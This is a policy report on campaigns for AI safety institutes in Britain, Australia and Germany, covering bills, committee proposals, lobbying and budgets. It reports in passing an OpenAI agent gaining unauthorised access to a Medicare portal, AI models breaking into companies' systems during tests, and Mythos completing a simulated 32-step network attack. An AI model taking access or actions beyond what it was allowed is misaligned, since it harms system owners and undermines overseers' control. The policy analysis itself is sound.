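The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace, get around or disable the human authorities in charge. Defining it by ability avoids a technical threshold that new methods would soon make obsolete. But somebody would have to judge whether a system had that ability, preferably before anyone ran it. The ban would therefore depend on the kind of testing that UK AISI does and on access to systems, which the institute has no power to demand.

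Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government. Few such bills become law. Mondaq reported that the second reading, the first full debate, was due on 13 November and that the bill was unlikely to progress much further without government support. MPs often use these bills to draw attention to a cause, and ControlAI succeeded in that, since within weeks the AI minister was arguing publicly that Britain did not need a law against superintelligence.

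### The human rights committee's regulator

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers that published its own report on AI in September 2026. The committee's proposal is very different from ControlAI's. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee's notice announcing the report, says a great deal about discrimination, privacy and people's right to challenge AI decisions about them, but little about superintelligence.

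The committee found that British law applies to AI mainly once somebody uses it, which puts the responsibility on users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop a release they consider too dangerous. The committee noted that UK AISI has no statutory power to do either.

It therefore asked for a single independent regulator, set up by law. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that this body would receive complaints, monitor harms, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and punish companies that broke the rules. High-risk systems would face stricter duties than low-risk ones. Parliament would ban some uses, such as subliminal manipulation, after a public consultation on the details.

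This plan would revive the work on social harms that Kyle removed from UK AISI's remit in 2025, but assign it to a different body. It would also give one regulator responsibility for everything from recruitment software to models that can carry out cyberattacks. Few people are expert in both, so the new body would probably still need UK AISI's help with the most advanced models.

The witnesses included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose panel discussed who should be responsible for protecting human rights, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The government's witness defended the existing system, saying that the institute "complements the regulatory regimes we have" and that its staff often speak to Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. On this view, UK AISI can strengthen existing regulators by sharing what it knows.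 But its advice cannot give any regulator powers that Parliament has not granted.

### Guardrails for Growth

The Commons business committee published its report on 18 November 2026. Seven of its 11 members, including Byrne, belong to the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack. The committee praises UK AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but states that the institute "is not a regulator". It argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to new models, that companies will disclose incidents, or that they will act when the institute's assessment differs from their own.

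The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. According to SCL, an association for technology lawyers, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and UK AISI would supply the technical evidence for those decisions. A new regulator would enforce the resulting rules. It could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already on the market.

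Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Any important change to a system's abilities or safeguards would trigger a new assessment. The committee also asked for compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Some of the evidence for these proposals came from a hearing on 13 October. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees spoke first, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally UK AISI and government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns. The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models,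 but each sets its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it.

SCL attributes the proposal for a separate regulator to the committee, not to any of these witnesses. The witnesses supplied evidence of the gaps. The organisations that argued publicly for a particular design for UK AISI got only part of what they wanted. The committee agreed with the Tony Blair Institute that UK AISI should not regulate, and with ControlAI that somebody should be able to stop a release.

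### Would enforcement powers cost the institute its access?

The main objection to giving UK AISI such powers is that companies would stop trusting it. The Tony Blair Institute warns that becoming a regulator would threaten UK AISI's work. A developer that shares an unreleased model also reveals its weaknesses, and UK AISI's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements. De Zoete told Byrne that the staff talk to developers every day. If the same staff could block a launch worth billions, the developer's lawyers would have good reason to limit those conversations to what the law required, and a legal right of access to the model would not make engineers volunteer their concerns about it.

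Supporters of legal powers can reply that goodwill has already failed when it was most needed. Trust between scientists did not get the institute access to Mythos 5.1 or prevent the White House's request three weeks later. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules also suggests that at least one leading developer would keep cooperating if the law required it to.

The business committee would separate testing from regulation, so that companies can keep talking to scientists who have no power to punish them. This works well when UK AISI advises ministers on general questions, such as how much help with weapons a model may safely give, because that advice need not reveal any company's secrets. It works less well when the regulator has to decide about a particular model, because the regulator would naturally want the institute's results, and a developer that expected them to be passed on would treat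 the institute's testers as inspectors.

Parliament could forbid the institute to share its test results with a regulator, as H.R. 9363 would prevent American regulators from using information that developers volunteer. But then the regulator would need its own testers, and Britain would have two public bodies competing for the same few experts. As a compromise, Parliament could let the institute pass on only evidence of severe danger, with the conditions written into law so that developers know them in advance.

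There is no direct evidence of how developers would react, because UK AISI has never had such powers. The objection is most convincing against ControlAI's design, in which one body would both test and license. It is weak against a law that only secures the institute, because such a law would not change developers' position.

Every design with legal force also faces a problem of jurisdiction. As the business committee acknowledges, companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Britain can set conditions for selling a model in the country, but a company might respond by launching there late or not at all. Such conditions have even less force for models that anyone can download, since nobody can reliably recall them after release.

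Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access. It could help private British testing firms become trusted providers, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and study neglected problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. Other national institutes already use UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect. These changes would keep the institute useful if Washington cut off access again, but the government would then learn about the most dangerous models later than it does now.

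### The directors' letter and Burnham's response

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page warning, which the institute published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

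The directors' main concern was that companies are using AI to build the next generation of AI. In August, Claude models did most of the work on 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to a summary of the letter by the business publication Inc. Russia. The average OpenAI researcher was managing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six days' work each day. The directors acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers themselves, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

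They also warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A law that gives the institute access only before a public launch would not cover models that stay inside the company. The business committee had already asked for safeguards during development as well. Sobel's bill would also cover development, but only of systems that met its definition of superintelligence.

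The directors planned to publish draft voluntary standards for industry within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research and risk management. As ministry officials, they could hardly campaign in public for powers their ministers had not proposed. But they described a system in which developers set their own limits and outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to them, which is much the same problem the two committees wanted a regulator to solve.

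Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching a "tipping point". The 10 Downing Street statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. It also set out a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". Under the compact's principles, humans would stay in control of AI, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

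Burnham's statement gave the institute more prominence but no new powers. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The only legislation in the statement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns organisations that attackers might target, such as hospitals and water companies. Reactions in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* include praise for his new interest in the subject and a complaint that it took a cyberattack on the welfare ministry to prompt it.

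An international agreement would suit AI better than a British law, since the leading developers are abroad. But it would need the support of President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The business committee had warned ministers not to let the search for an agreement delay safeguards at home. The committee's proposed bill would have to wait for the next session of Parliament, which Mondaq does not expect before late 2027. The G20 leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027.

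## The Australian campaign: from open letter to institute

Australian campaigners first had to persuade their government to create an AI safety institute, whereas British campaigners already have one and argue about its powers. The Australian government agreed in November 2025, more than two years after the campaigners' first letter. Good Ancestors, a charity that promotes policies with long-term benefits, organised most of the campaign through Australians for AI Safety, a group of experts and members of the public. Greg Sadler, the charity's chief executive, speaks for both.

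### The first letter

In July 2023 the group wrote to Ed Husic, the industry minister, who was consulting the public on how to regulate AI. The signatories wanted him to consider longer-term dangers when negotiating global agreements and to give universities more support for safety research. Sadler complained that Husic had dismissed the possibility of a catastrophe as "darkly negative", according to Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI* (2023).

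The signatories did not yet ask for an institute. The press release came closest, noting that Singapore had set up a foundation to develop AI tests and Britain was planning a government lab, while Australia had proposed nothing similar. The campaigners later described the government's 2025 announcement as a response to calls "dating back to 2023" (*AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement*, 2025). Their general concern about AI safety did date back to 2023, but they asked for an institute only later.

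Husic's further consultations led to a paper on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI systems. He was moving towards regulation, but not towards a government body that could test models.

### A promise to hold the government to

The Seoul summit of May 2024 gave the campaigners a better argument. They could now ask a sceptical minister why he had not kept the promise his government made there, without first having to convince him that AI might be catastrophic.

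They first made this argument to a Senate inquiry into AI adoption. More than 40 Australian experts sent the committee a joint submission asking for an institute, and Sadler gave evidence in August, as did Soroush Pour, whose company, Harmony Intelligence, works with developers and governments on testing AI models. Pour said an institute could help create "a powerful new export industry", which would presumably benefit firms like his. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* reports that Microsoft's Lee Hickin also saw value in Australia joining the other countries with institutes.

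David Pocock, an independent senator, heard what Canada and Britain were spending on their institutes and said it seemed "very doable". He recommended an Australian institute when the committee reported in November 2024, but neither major party took a position. The government did not formally reply to the committee until April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026), after it had funded the institute.

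### Was Australia the only country that had not acted?

By March 2025 the campaigners were arguing that Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul commitments without an AI safety institute. Sadler said this set "a dangerous precedent", according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025). Two months later the group told the new ministers that every other signatory had met its commitment.

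The claim was wrong. Germany had signed the same statement of intent but did not decide to create its institute until June 2026, more than six months after Australia announced one. Italy had also signed, and appears to have had no dedicated institute in early 2025. Unlike those two countries, Australia had helped found the international network of institutes.

The Australian campaigners could argue that the European Union's AI Office served as a safety institute for Germany and Italy, though German campaigners rejected that idea. The Australians also presented the promise as firmer than it was in the Seoul texts.

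The exaggeration does not seem to have hurt the campaign. Ministers eventually described the commitment in much the same terms, and after a year of inaction the government would have gained little by pointing out that Germany was just as late.

### The budget and the election

In January 2025 Good Ancestors asked the Treasury to fund an AI safety institute. Besides making an economic case, the charity cited the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The commission had recommended more technical expertise in overseeing automated systems. This gave the Treasury a reason to act unrelated to catastrophic risks or foreign summits.

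The open letter followed on 24 March, the day before the federal budget and about six weeks before an election. Its signatories asked the next government to create an AI safety institute and pass an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk systems. They compared AI with aviation, where strict safety rules help people trust the product. The budget contained no money for an institute.

The campaigners then asked parties and candidates for their positions and published the answers as a scorecard. The Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party and the right-wing Trumpet of Patriots fully supported both requests, as did Pocock and some other independents. The Libertarian Party mostly opposed them as "government schemes". The conservative Coalition accused Labor of inaction but gave no clear position of its own, and both received a question mark, according to Australians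 for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The organisers had hoped that small parties and independents would hold the balance of power after the election. Labor instead won a large majority, so it did not need the votes of those who had made promises. The scorecard still gave the campaign publicity. The organisers said tens of thousands of people had used it, though they did not say how many then contacted a candidate.

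### How the campaigners reached the new ministers

The election also brought a change of minister, which may have helped the campaign more than the scorecard did. Tim Ayres replaced Husic, and Andrew Charlton became assistant minister for technology. Ayres received the open letter, signed by hundreds of people, on his first day. Good Ancestors also published a white paper asking the government to create the institute, pass an AI Act, host the next AI summit and revise its voluntary safety standard (*New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*, 2025).

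In August the charity published what it called a stress test of Australian law. It had asked 64 experts whether existing measures could deal with five threats from AI. A chart in Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) shows that about 80 percent considered them inadequate against AI agents that take unauthorised actions. The experts concluded that no existing regulator was responsible for the general-purpose models themselves.

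Emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law show the campaign's later steps. An official introduced Good Ancestors to the head of the department's technology policy division, who later cleared the plan for the institute. On 5 November Good Ancestors and CivAI, an American organisation, held a breakfast at Parliament House to demonstrate how people could misuse AI. Charlton attended and, according to a follow-up email, was keen to hear more from the campaigners while the government wrote its National AI Plan.

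That email, sent on 17 November, also described how hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Good Ancestors asked for the plan to include an institute and a system for reporting AI incidents. Three days later its representatives met one of Charlton's staff and sent a proposal for the institute that afternoon. They had written it about a year earlier with "Gradient", presumably the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation.

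By then ministers had almost certainly decided to set up the institute. In a brief dated that month, officials recorded that they had supplied a draft media release and talking points on 20 and 21 November (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2026). Ayres later said work on the institute had been going on for months. The meeting on 20 November therefore came too late to cause the decision, although earlier campaigning could have contributed to it.

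On the morning of 24 November, Charlton's office contacted Good Ancestors again, and the charity supplied a supportive quote within three hours. The government announced the institute the next day. Ayres and Charlton's release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025), quoted only the two ministers, but Sadler used almost the same words as the supplied quote in his group's release. At this stage, the office seems to have wanted the campaigners' approval more than their advice.

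### Why the government agreed

Charlton told reporters that Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute" in Seoul and was now keeping that commitment. Ayres also cited Seoul, according to the transcript *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025). These remarks are the best evidence that the campaigners chose the right argument. They do not show that the government acted because of the campaign, since a minister who had decided for other reasons would still have mentioned the promise.

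Sadler said the institute "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from those who signed letters, made submissions and contacted politicians. These people did keep attention on a commitment that Husic had not acted on for a year. But the Business Council of Australia and the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia had also called for an institute. A week before the announcement, Australia's academy of technology and engineering had recommended one in a report on AI investment (ATSE, *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity*, 2025). Microsoft and trade unions welcomed the decision (Dudley-Nicholson, *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, 2025).

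Australia's allies may have influenced the decision too. Officials told Ayres that the announcement would reaffirm commitments Australia had made at three international summits. The network of institutes was due to meet in San Diego on 4 and 5 December, and Australia would have been in an awkward position if it had arrived without an institute again. Neither fact shows that an ally applied pressure, and Australia's desire to look reliable would explain both.

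The technology industry's dislike of an AI Act is another possible explanation. In March 2025 an American trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta complained to the Trump administration about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI. The next month, Sadler warned in The Strategist that an AI Act might face "a rocky political path" and said that an institute would avoid those risks. In August the Productivity Commission recommended pausing work on mandatory guardrails, while Labor members of parliament disagreed about whether to follow Husic's broad approach or Ayres's lighter one.

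A week after announcing the institute, the government published its National AI Plan, which relied on existing laws and regulators. ABC News (2026), the Australian public broadcaster's news service, reported that the government had dropped the AI Act, a central AI regulator and a permanent expert advisory body. Officials had described the institute to Ayres as "a key element" of the new approach. This fits the idea that the institute replaced the act, which would have made it attractive to both ministers and companies.

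The campaigners presented the institute as the politically safer of their two requests, which may have made it easier for the government to grant only one of them. There is no direct evidence of a bargain, and the department redacted the passages about cabinet's deliberations from the briefs it released.

### What the campaigners got

| What campaigners wanted | What the government did |
|---|---|
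| An independent institute | Created a branch of the industry department |
| A$8 million to A$50 million a year | Provided A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year |
| A focus on severe risks from frontier models | Gave the institute both frontier risks and everyday harms |
| A leader who specialises in frontier safety and is credible in Silicon Valley | Appointed Kate Conroy, a specialist in responsible AI |
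| An AI Act with mandatory guardrails | Dropped the idea in 2025, then promised a law after an incident in 2026 |

The funding averages A$7.45 million a year, slightly less than the lowest figure Good Ancestors had proposed. At two Australian dollars to the pound, UK AISI's yearly budget is almost 18 times as much. One advantage over American funding is that the Australian government has planned for the money to continue indefinitely from 2029–30, though a future government could still cut it.

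Like UK AISI, the institute has no founding law. In February 2026 officials told Charlton that it had "no statutory powers" and was not a compliance or enforcement body. The announcement, however, had promised an institute with the capability to ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law.

### A survey about working there

After the government announced the institute, Good Ancestors tried to influence how it would run. The charity asked people in AI safety and policy, including staff at leading developers and at other countries' institutes, what would persuade them to work there or put them off. On 9 December it sent early results to Charlton's office, which thanked the charity later that month and noted that it was already in touch with the department.

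The final survey covered 139 professionals. About 68 percent said strong international connections would attract people like them. Ninety percent said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal breaker, and more than half said the same of a budget below A$10 million a year, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). The institute's budget was below that level from the start. Its staff are public servants, subject to the usual rules on recruitment and conduct, which may not reassure people worried about bureaucracy.

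These answers need some caution because Good Ancestors had sought respondents among people already interested in AI safety, and people can call something a deal breaker in a survey without having to act on it. By July the institute had hired people who had worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind, so the small budget had not put everyone off.

In November Alexander Saeri, a researcher who had supported the campaign, said the institute must focus on risks that could cause severe or catastrophic harm. But only 31 percent of survey respondents wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks alone, while 58 percent wanted it to also cover broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy. The broad remit the government gave the institute was therefore closer to what most respondents wanted.

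### The institute's first months

Ayres had promised an institute in early 2026, and officials planned to have testing ready by the end of April. Conroy started as general manager in May. She is a philosopher who has worked on AI ethics for the Queensland government and the armed forces, and leads work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force (Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*, 2026). In July Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month.

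The institute has four teams. One watches for emerging risks, another tests models, a third advises agencies on best practice, and the last works with regulators and tracks whether they act on the risks the institute finds. Advice for businesses and the public goes through the separate National AI Centre. In his speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton described the staff's backgrounds but did not give their number.

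Paul Salmon, who signed the March 2025 letter, became the safety institute's research lead for safety science in July. One of the safety institute's first projects, on the risks of many AI agents interacting, is a collaboration with the Gradient Institute. If that is the "Gradient" in the emails, it helped propose the safety institute and now works with it. As with the American consortium, the people who lobbied for the safety institute have expertise it needs, but some of them also benefit from it.

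In May Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. The British agreement covers sharing research and information, and allows for staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). This may help a small institute more than a modest budget increase would, because it gives the institute testing methods that took Britain years to develop. Australia's AI Safety Institute also has voluntary agreements with frontier developers, so it depends on their goodwill, as UK AISI does.

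The institute has so far provided little evidence for the campaign's argument that it would increase public trust in AI. In a University of Queensland survey that the campaigners cited in November 2025, 90 percent of respondents said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute. In a poll published in Minderoo's *AI attitudes report* (2026), only 9 percent of Australians had heard of the institute or the National AI Plan. The poll was taken before the institute opened, but the institute will struggle to become well known because it leaves public communication to another agency.

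### What advocates ask for now

Several supporters want a stronger institute. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had asked for a "well-resourced and independent" one (Chaney, 2025). In mid-2026 the legal academic Henry Fraser argued that it should be much better funded.

Good Ancestors has moved on to more specific requests. In May 2026 it coordinated a letter to the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, from more than 125 people. They asked her to allow imports of custom-made DNA only from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences, which she could do under existing law. They also wanted the new institute to help review the system. The signatories included a manager at Anthropic, a lobbyist from the American group ARI, and Chaney.

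The charity has also sided with developers in one dispute, over copyright. It proposed letting AI companies pay for a permit that would give them legal certainty on copyright when training models in Australia, while a separate public fund would support Australian creators. In an email to Charlton's office in March 2026, it called the position "slightly uncomfortable" because it usually wanted more regulation of the industry. The proposal could make it easier for the charity to work with developers, but some creators and their allies may trust it less.

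An incident in June 2026 put the campaigners' other main request, an AI Act, back on the government's agenda. An OpenAI agent looking for information on public health spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI said the access was unintentional and that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced compulsory incident reporting and a safety regulator that could impose large fines. He plans to put an AI bill to parliament in 2027, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* (2026), a Czech account of a Reuters report.

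The experts in the 2025 stress test had warned about this kind of unauthorised action, so the campaigners already had an argument when the government needed one. But ministers had rejected an AI Act eight months after the open letter, and they changed course only after the breach.

The plan's implications for the institute are still unclear. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* (2026) describes the institute as the new regulator's technical adviser. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the institute would independently assess models, but ČT24 assigns that job to the regulator. If the regulator does its own testing, it will compete for specialists with the institute, which will have about A$7.5 million a year to retain them.

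## The German campaign: from think-tank paper to cabinet decision

Germany decided in June 2026 to create its institute, about half a year after Australia announced one. The German campaigners mostly addressed ministries and members of parliament, and had no equivalent of the Australian election scorecard. Their work is easier to date because Germany's public lobby register contains some of the papers they sent to officials. In Australia, similar documents became public only through a freedom of information request.

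### What the lobby register requires

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, has run the lobbying register since January 2022. The Bundestag's *Consolidated version of the Lobbying Register Act* (2024) covers any contact meant to influence a decision by parliament or the federal government, including contact with ministry officials down to heads of division. An organisation must register if it lobbies regularly, if somebody pays it to lobby, or if it makes more than 30 separate contacts within three months.

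Registered organisations publish the names of their lobbyists, their annual lobbying spending and their largest donors. The governing parties proposed stricter disclosure in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lobbyregistergesetzes* (2023). Since March 2024, lobbyists have also had to name the law or policy they want to influence. They must upload the main papers they send to officials, with the date and the offices that received them.

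Lobbyists have until the end of the quarter to upload a paper to the register, so the public may first see it almost three months after officials do. The register is therefore more useful for reconstructing a campaign than for following one as it happens.

The register also has gaps. Lobbyists do not have to list their meetings. People do not have to register contact that consists of answering a ministry's direct request for information or speaking at a public committee hearing. Public bodies carrying out their public functions are also exempt, including state governments and probably most universities.

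### The first requests

On 17 March 2025, Philip Fox and Anton Leicht of the think tank Kira published an article calling for a German institute in Tagesspiegel Background, a specialist briefing on digital policy. Kira sent it to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries for digital affairs and the economy the same day, according to Kira's register entry. Germany had held an election three weeks earlier and the parties were still negotiating a coalition, so the ministers in these offices were about to leave office. But the article was addressed to the next government, and most officials stay when the government changes.

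Fox and Leicht proposed at most three tasks for the institute: spotting new trends in AI early, advising the government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on threats. They wanted the institute to be a company owned by the federal government, with a budget of around €60 million a year. To show that Germany could not count on its allies, they cited a report from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, that proposed an AI coalition of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

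They also described the Seoul commitment more carefully than the Australian campaigners did, and named both Germany and Italy as signatories that had not yet joined the international network of institutes.

Kira first registered the request on 26 March 2025, but the current wording dates from 30 June 2026. In it, Kira asks for an exemption from the limits on public-sector pay and, eventually, access to classified information. Neither is in the article, so Kira may have added both as the plans became more concrete.

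Like Kira, a group of German AI researchers had called for an institute, in an open letter shortly before the article appeared. According to Fox and Leicht, the signatories warned that a "second wave" of institutes was forming abroad while Germany still lacked a coordinated approach. A single open letter does not require anyone to register as a lobbyist.

The digital industry association Bitkom also asked for an institute in 2025, but without much emphasis. Its *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* lists ten recommendations and mentions an institute for "national security questions" of AI only in the last, in the same line as a national AI council. Computing power, research funding, training data and a two-year delay to the EU's rules for high-risk AI all come earlier in the list.

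### A broader concept from researchers

In October 2025 a group of researchers proposed a German AI Safety Institute with a wider role. *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, a notice from CERTAIN, a research centre on trusted AI, lists seven authors. Three worked at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and two at CISPA, a national centre for information security. The other two were at the universities of Oxford and Freiburg.

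One of them, Kevin Baum, said Germany should not simply build another centre and fragment the field further. He described the institute as an umbrella organisation with links to standards bodies, frontier developers, German industry, researchers and the existing authorities. Its purpose would be to enable the use of AI, not to slow it down.

According to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026), the DFKI researchers also wanted the institute to cover privacy, ethics and human oversight. Their proposed institute would have examined how employers, hospitals, public services and the police use AI. Kira wanted to leave out such general social effects.

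DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, joined the calls for a German AI safety institute in early 2026, when an international panel of scientists published its yearly report on AI safety. Krüger had advised the panel on Germany's behalf. In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), he said that other major AI nations were a step ahead and that Germany needed an institute to advise the government continuously.

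ControlAI, the nonprofit behind the British bill to ban superintelligence, had entered the German register in January. The first version of its entry, *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026), asked for safety standards and oversight of advanced AI but did not mention an institute. Although ControlAI wanted the strongest controls, it was therefore not obviously part of the campaign for an institute.

### How Mythos changed the debate

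For about a year, the requests produced no visible decision. Then Anthropic developed Mythos, and UK AISI tested how well it could attack computer networks.

Testers gave the AI model Mythos a simulated company network and an attack that required 32 steps, from gathering information to taking full control. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. These figures come from *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (Rothe, Abbou and colleagues, 2026), a letter that Germany's AI industry association, the KI Bundesverband, sent to politicians on 7 May 2026. A simulation cannot show how Mythos would perform against a bank with security staff actively defending it, but the result was alarming enough to make the news in Germany. Wählisch dates the wider public interest in an institute to a debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against the German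 financial system.

The tests also strengthened the campaign by giving politicians an example of what Fox and Leicht had warned about a year earlier, that Germany would depend on what its allies chose to share. CERTAIN pointed out that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release of Mythos. The KI Bundesverband complained that Europe had no access to such models and no reliable picture of what they could do. By "Europe" it must have meant the European Union, since the evidence came from London.

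The example is weaker evidence than campaigners suggested. A German institute founded in 2025 might not have received Mythos either, because even UK AISI's access depended on goodwill, as became clear when it was interrupted in September 2026. But an institute would at least have given the government people who could interpret the British results.

### A letter that changed its purpose

The KI Bundesverband, which represents more than 600 AI companies, sent its letter to the Chancellery, nine ministries and members of the Bundestag. The signatories asked for German and European AI systems to detect and stop cyberattacks, a place for AI models in the national cybersecurity strategy, research funding for attacking models to find their weaknesses, and a temporary task force of experts from business, science and the security agencies. They did not ask for an AI safety institute.

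But the association's register entry for the letter, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* ("Creation of an AI Safety Institute"; KI Bundesverband, 2026), describes an institute as the main demand. The association made the entry on 29 June, three weeks after the government had decided to create an institute. It may have asked for one earlier in conversations that left no record. It may also have chosen the title with hindsight, since lobbyists have to name the proposal they want to influence and the government's new institute was by then an obvious choice. Anyone who read only the entry would conclude that the association had campaigned for an institute before the decision, but the letter does not support that.

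A second entry, by the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz, has the same title and much the same description. The academy registered nine minutes earlier (Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026)). According to the association's own entry, it wholly owns the academy, which lobbies on its behalf (KI Bundesverband (2026)). Counting entries would therefore exaggerate the support, as counting signatures did with the American coalition letters.

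The association's members also had a commercial interest, since German companies would presumably have built some of the defensive systems it wanted the country to buy. Business experts would have sat on the task force. These interests help explain why the letter focuses more on new technology than on a government tester, though they don't make the warning about Mythos wrong.

### The decision of June 2026

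The government was already planning to create an institute when Bitkom published its position paper in June 2026, so Bitkom wrote five pages on what the institute should look like. The paper opens with Mythos and expands the single line of 2025 into a detailed design with tasks, a budget and conditions for success.

On 8 June the National Security Council, a cabinet committee, approved the institute. The chancellor chairs the council, so the decision carried more weight than an announcement by one minister. The institute was to analyse the abilities and risks of modern AI models, work with similar bodies abroad and develop common standards with them, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. The immediate concern was how advanced models would affect German cybersecurity.

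The next day the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the institute would follow the British model (dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026)). Kira and Bitkom had both recommended that model. They may have persuaded him, but UK AISI was also the obvious choice after its work on Mythos. The ministries had also already been discussing an institute with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) that spring. The timing suggests that Mythos led to the decision and that the campaigners had designs ready when ministers needed them.

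OpenAI joined in later, on 5 August, when its Irish subsidiary registered a single sentence saying it supported a German institute and was contributing its experience from abroad (OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026)). The company attached no paper and listed no recipients, so its preferred design is unknown. The government was still working out the design of the institute, which would test OpenAI's models.

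### A quiet opening in Berlin

The government announced the start of the institute, which it calls AISI Deutschland, on 31 August without a ceremony or photo opportunity, as dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* reported. Work had begun by early August. In this first phase the institute is "virtual", meaning that it consists of people from two existing agencies and is not a legal entity. This let the government start it within three months, without a new law.

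The BSI deals with security, which covers attacks on and misuse of AI systems. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks and now helps enforce the EU's AI Act, deals with safety. dpa-AFX explained safety as protection against unintended errors, such as a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late or a medical system missing a tumour.

Safety campaigners elsewhere usually mean something different by "safety", and their main worry, loss of control, does not fit the division between the two agencies very well. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to admit that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Such an event is both an unintended error and a cyberattack, so it would fall within both agencies' remits. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), published on the city's business promotion site, Invest in Berlin,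 reports that the two agencies are increasingly looking at loss of control together.

### Demands and results

| Issue | What campaigners asked for | Position after the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | A scientific adviser that does not regulate | Officially not a regulator, but built from two agencies with enforcement powers |
| Scope | Bitkom: frontier models and national security. DFKI researchers: also privacy, ethics, work and healthcare | Security and safety of advanced models first; a broader second phase without clear limits |
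| Legal form | A state-owned company that can pay more than a public authority | No decision |
| Budget | Kira: about €60 million a year. Bitkom: €100 million for the first two years, then at least €75 million a year | No long-term figure |
| Location | Saarbrücken, Munich, Dresden or Darmstadt, depending on who was asking | Berlin for the first phase; the second is open |

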